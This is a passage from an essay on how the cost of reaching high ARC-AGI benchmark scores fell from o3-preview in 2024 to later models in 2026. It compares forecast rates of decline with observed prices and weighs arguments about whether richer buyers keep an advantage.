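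Ord had wondered whether expensive tiers would bring in enough revenue to be worth offering. If a fifth of subscribers move up to a plan that costs ten times as much, that plan brings in twice the revenue of the one below it. If fewer than a tenth do, it brings in less, and the company has little reason to keep adding tiers. OpenAI's sales pause and its new $500 plan suggest that enough people are willing to pay, although $500 is only two and a half times the previous top price.

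People who want only a few excellent answers don't need these plans. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that developers can also pay for the model by the token, at a standard rate that doubled to $20 per million output tokens on 1 December. At that rate, a 10,000-token answer costs about 20 cents.

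## How fast did the cost fall, and does that answer the worry?

Many people who dismissed the worry about unequal access expected o3's price to fall sharply. Krier complained that critics ignored how quickly costs had fallen for every earlier model, and recalled that early Ericsson phones were close to luxury goods. In ARC Prize's December 2024 report, Chollet expected cost-performance to "improve quite dramatically" over the next few months and years, and advised readers to plan for AI that could soon compete with people on price. Neither gave a rate, but in February 2025 Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.

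As evidence, Altman said that OpenAI's price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, in a passage that Willison quoted on his blog. That is much faster than tenfold a year. But even if each token is cheaper, an answer can cost more when a model writes far more tokens per puzzle, as o3-preview did compared with o1.

Ord agreed that AI costs often come down quickly, but thought a thousandfold gap was still a big deal. His January 2025 essay for Forethought used Epoch AI's estimates of two trends. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of 3 each year, and compute itself gets about 1.4 times cheaper. Multiplying the two gives

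3 × 1.4 ≈ 4 times cheaper each year, and 4⁵ ≈ 1,000.

Getting from o3's $3,000 a puzzle to a person's $3 would therefore take about five years, or three at Altman's rate. Ord concluded that OpenAI had given an early look at what ordinary spending should buy in 2030. His best guess was that AI would score above 88% at human-level cost in less than six years. He warned that Epoch's factor of 3 was uncertain and described progress in training, which might be a poor guide to progress in inference.

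In April 2025, Ord wrote that many people had told him the price would soon come down, but that when he checked, it had gone up tenfold. This was poor evidence against their prediction because, as he explained two posts later, only ARC Prize's estimate had changed. ARC Prize's next revision lowered the estimate by a factor of 7.5, which didn't reflect a change in anyone's costs either.

### The record on ARC-AGI-1

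OpenAI released o3 that same month. The released version scored 53%, well below the December scores. On its high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 semi-private puzzles in ARC Prize's test. Of those answers, 82% were correct, but ARC Prize warned that these puzzles were probably the easier ones. OpenAI still didn't sell a system that scored 87.5%, so nobody could tell how fast the price of that score was falling until another model matched it.

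Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 87.5% in November 2025 at a presumed cost of $44 a puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis*, a forum post from that month. The post lists the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro at 75% and $0.49 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro followed in December with 90.5% at $11.64. ARC Prize put the gain in efficiency over o3-preview at 390-fold, in an announcement quoted in Willison's *GPT-5.2* (2025). With the original price estimate for o3-preview, the gain would be about 290-fold.

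The cost then fell much further. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a results page dated 31 July 2026, lists a Chinese open-weight model at 89.0% for two cents a puzzle. The table compares these results with what the high-compute run, now estimated at $4,560, would have cost by each date at Ord's rate of decline or Altman's.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle | At 4x a year | At 10x a year |
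|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, high-compute run | 87.5% | $4,560 | $4,560 | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | about $44 | $1,290 | $560 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | $1,140 | $456 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $0.02 | $490 | $110 |

GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than a person, but DeepSeek's model cost 150 times less than Ord's $3 figure for a person and 250 times less than the $5 that ARC Prize paid. Ord's estimate of "less than 6 years" was therefore correct, but the fall below human cost took at most 19 months, so his five-year calculation was much too slow. Altman's rate was also too slow. The choice of price estimate for o3-preview now hardly matters, since even the lowest implies about a 170,000-fold fall.

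### How much of the fall is real?

Part of a fall that large could come from abandoning a very wasteful procedure, since most of the high-compute run's samples may have added nothing. The low-compute run is a fairer baseline because six samples leave much less room for waste. It scored 75.7% for about $27. After 11 months, Gemini 3 Pro got almost the same score for about 55 times less, and after 19 months, DeepSeek's model got a much better one for over 1,000 times less. At Altman's rate, the cost would have fallen by factors of about 8 and 40 over those periods. The cost therefore fell faster than either forecast, though by a far smaller factor than the headline comparison suggests.

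Cheaper tokens explain none of GPT-5.2 Pro's improvement. OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for it, about twice the o3-pro price that ARC Prize uses for o3-preview. At that rate, $11.64 pays for at most 69,000 tokens. The high-compute run used 57 million. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore did better with little more billed text than o3-preview wrote in a single attempt. (OpenAI may not bill for all of the work that its Pro models do, so the real saving in compute could be smaller.)

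DeepSeek's tokens were probably cheaper too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) gives the next version's off-peak price as $0.60 per million output tokens. If the July model cost about the same, two cents bought about 33,000 tokens. That is about 1,700 times fewer tokens than the high-compute run used, at a price per token about 130 times lower.

Practice on the puzzles is harder to rule out. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, and ARC Prize thought even the released o3 had probably been exposed to some of its puzzles indirectly. Later models have had more time for such exposure. The released o3 also scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format published in March 2025, which suggests that little of its ability on the old puzzles carried over.

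But costs have fallen on ARC-AGI-2 as well. The best entry in the 2025 prize competition scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize, and DeepSeek's July 2026 model scored 61.4% at $0.04. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 in the spring of 2026, while the previous leader, a version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 84.6% at $13.62. OpenAI had roughly doubled its price per token for GPT-5.5, so the saving again came from using fewer tokens. Familiarity with the format may have helped with ARC-AGI-2 too, but leaked answers to the 2019 puzzles can't explain these results.

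Every result in the table came from a newly trained model, so the lower prices don't mean that o3-preview itself became cheaper. The price per puzzle also doesn't show what the training cost. This matters to someone who wants o3-preview's other abilities and not just solved puzzles, because a cheap model that matches it on coloured grids may not match it on other tasks.

### Cheaper for everyone

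Belfield anticipated this objection, agreeing that inference would quickly get much cheaper but arguing that people could still convert money into better outcomes. If everyone's costs fall, richer companies can buy even more. Altman also said that lower prices lead to much more use, which supports the point that companies would buy more.

Whether richer buyers also pull further ahead in quality is a different matter. Suppose that a score rises by *b* points for each tenfold increase in compute, as on Ord's log-x charts, and that a rich buyer spends *R* on a question while a poorer one spends *P*. The difference between their scores is

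gap = b × log₁₀(R / P).

If compute becomes ten times cheaper, both buyers can use ten times as much, and both gain *b* points. On this simple model, lower prices therefore leave the gap unchanged. Belfield's "even more" might suggest that they widen it, while Krier, in his reply, seems to assume that they narrow it.

The gap closes only when the poorer buyer gets near the maximum score. This has largely happened on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Results* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 94.5% in September 2026 and the leading models at 98.5%, so a richer buyer can gain only four points by choosing a leading model. Many useful tasks have a similar ceiling. For example, once a tax return is correct, spending more can't make it more accurate. Belfield's reply is stronger for work that can always be improved, or where the other side is also using AI.

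Mowshowitz saw the high price as the cost of getting a future capability early. Anyone who waits gets the same answer for much less, but he thought paying to skip the wait was obviously worthwhile in some cases. He also expected that once o3's answers were cheap, people would want answers from its successors, which would cost even more.

On ARC-AGI-1, the money bought a lead of about a year. In December 2024, the high-compute run achieved a result that cost about $12 a puzzle a year later and two cents by the following July. A year's lead matters much more in a lawsuit or a race to develop a product than to someone who wants a competent answer to an ordinary medical question. Mowshowitz's reading depends on early access to future capability being for sale, but in this case only OpenAI could get it.

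### The lead on ARC-AGI-2

The lead was shorter on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.5 reached 85% in the spring of 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the prize competition, whose results were announced on 4 December, using open-source systems that can run offline. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% the year before. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a compute budget for competition entries of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Users who paid GPT-5.5's $1.87 per puzzle bought a lead of about seven months over systems that are now free to copy. The comparison is approximate, because ARC Prize tests competition entries and commercial models on different hidden puzzles.

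*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one entry that fits such a system into the budget. Frieder started with an open model of 176 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. He removed some of the model's specialised sub-networks, stored the rest at three bits per parameter, and trained the compressed model to stay close to the original. A small second model predicts upcoming tokens, which the large model can check faster than it can generate them. Several copies of the model then write and test programs for each puzzle, and another reviews their work. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for 12 hours.

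These savings took skilled work, and some of them apply only to puzzles. A person with $50 and no engineers could not have got the same result in the spring. They can now because the winning code is public, but that code won't help them with other work, such as a contract.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a better test of the two replies because companies had less time to prepare for it. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

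About four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had almost solved it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, gives results for two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. The costs below are for the whole test.

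| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the standard harness, going from medium to max effort added 24 points and cut the bill by almost half, whereas in the o3 chart the higher score cost more. ARC Prize attributes the saving to Astra needing fewer actions when it does more reasoning about each one, which reduces the total number of tokens. The choice of harness mattered even more. The provider adapter at high effort scored 37 points higher than the best standard result and cost about $7,000 less.

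OpenAI had found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to the same two changes, keeping the reasoning and condensing it. The Decoder reported that Chollet considered such settings fair if they were general-purpose and open to every customer, and if companies clearly stated the settings and the cost. He ruled out software built specifically for the benchmark.

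So a buyer's score depended on getting Astra, not on spending more on it afterwards. ARC Prize's list shows that the older tests reveal little about this.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
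| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 September | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.26% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the first two tests but nearly 70 points apart on the third. Part of that gap may come from the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% without one, according to Faisal. Even the lower score is far above that of DeepSeek's model. Astra's output tokens cost $50 per million, more than 80 times DeepSeek's off-peak price, and on these games the extra money bought an ability that the cheap model mostly lacked.

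That supports Belfield for now, but the competition results suggest it may not for long. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard with an open model running on one graphics processor for nine hours, and the competition's winner scored 72.56% in the final results. Both scores are higher than Astra's best on the standard harness three months earlier, which ARC Prize said cost $26,000. However, the entrants played different games and built their software for this test, which Chollet excludes from the main leaderboard. So they matched Astra's standard score at one activity, while an OpenAI customer gets a model that can do many others without having to build software for each.

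The best models have not become cheaper per token. OpenAI charged 1.4 times as much for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-5.1, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra's token prices were 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. On Artificial Analysis' coding tests, Astra scored two points higher than Sol and cost about the same per task, because it used a third as many tokens. But on the firm's broader index of intelligence, the two models tied at 61 points, and Astra cost 75% more per task.
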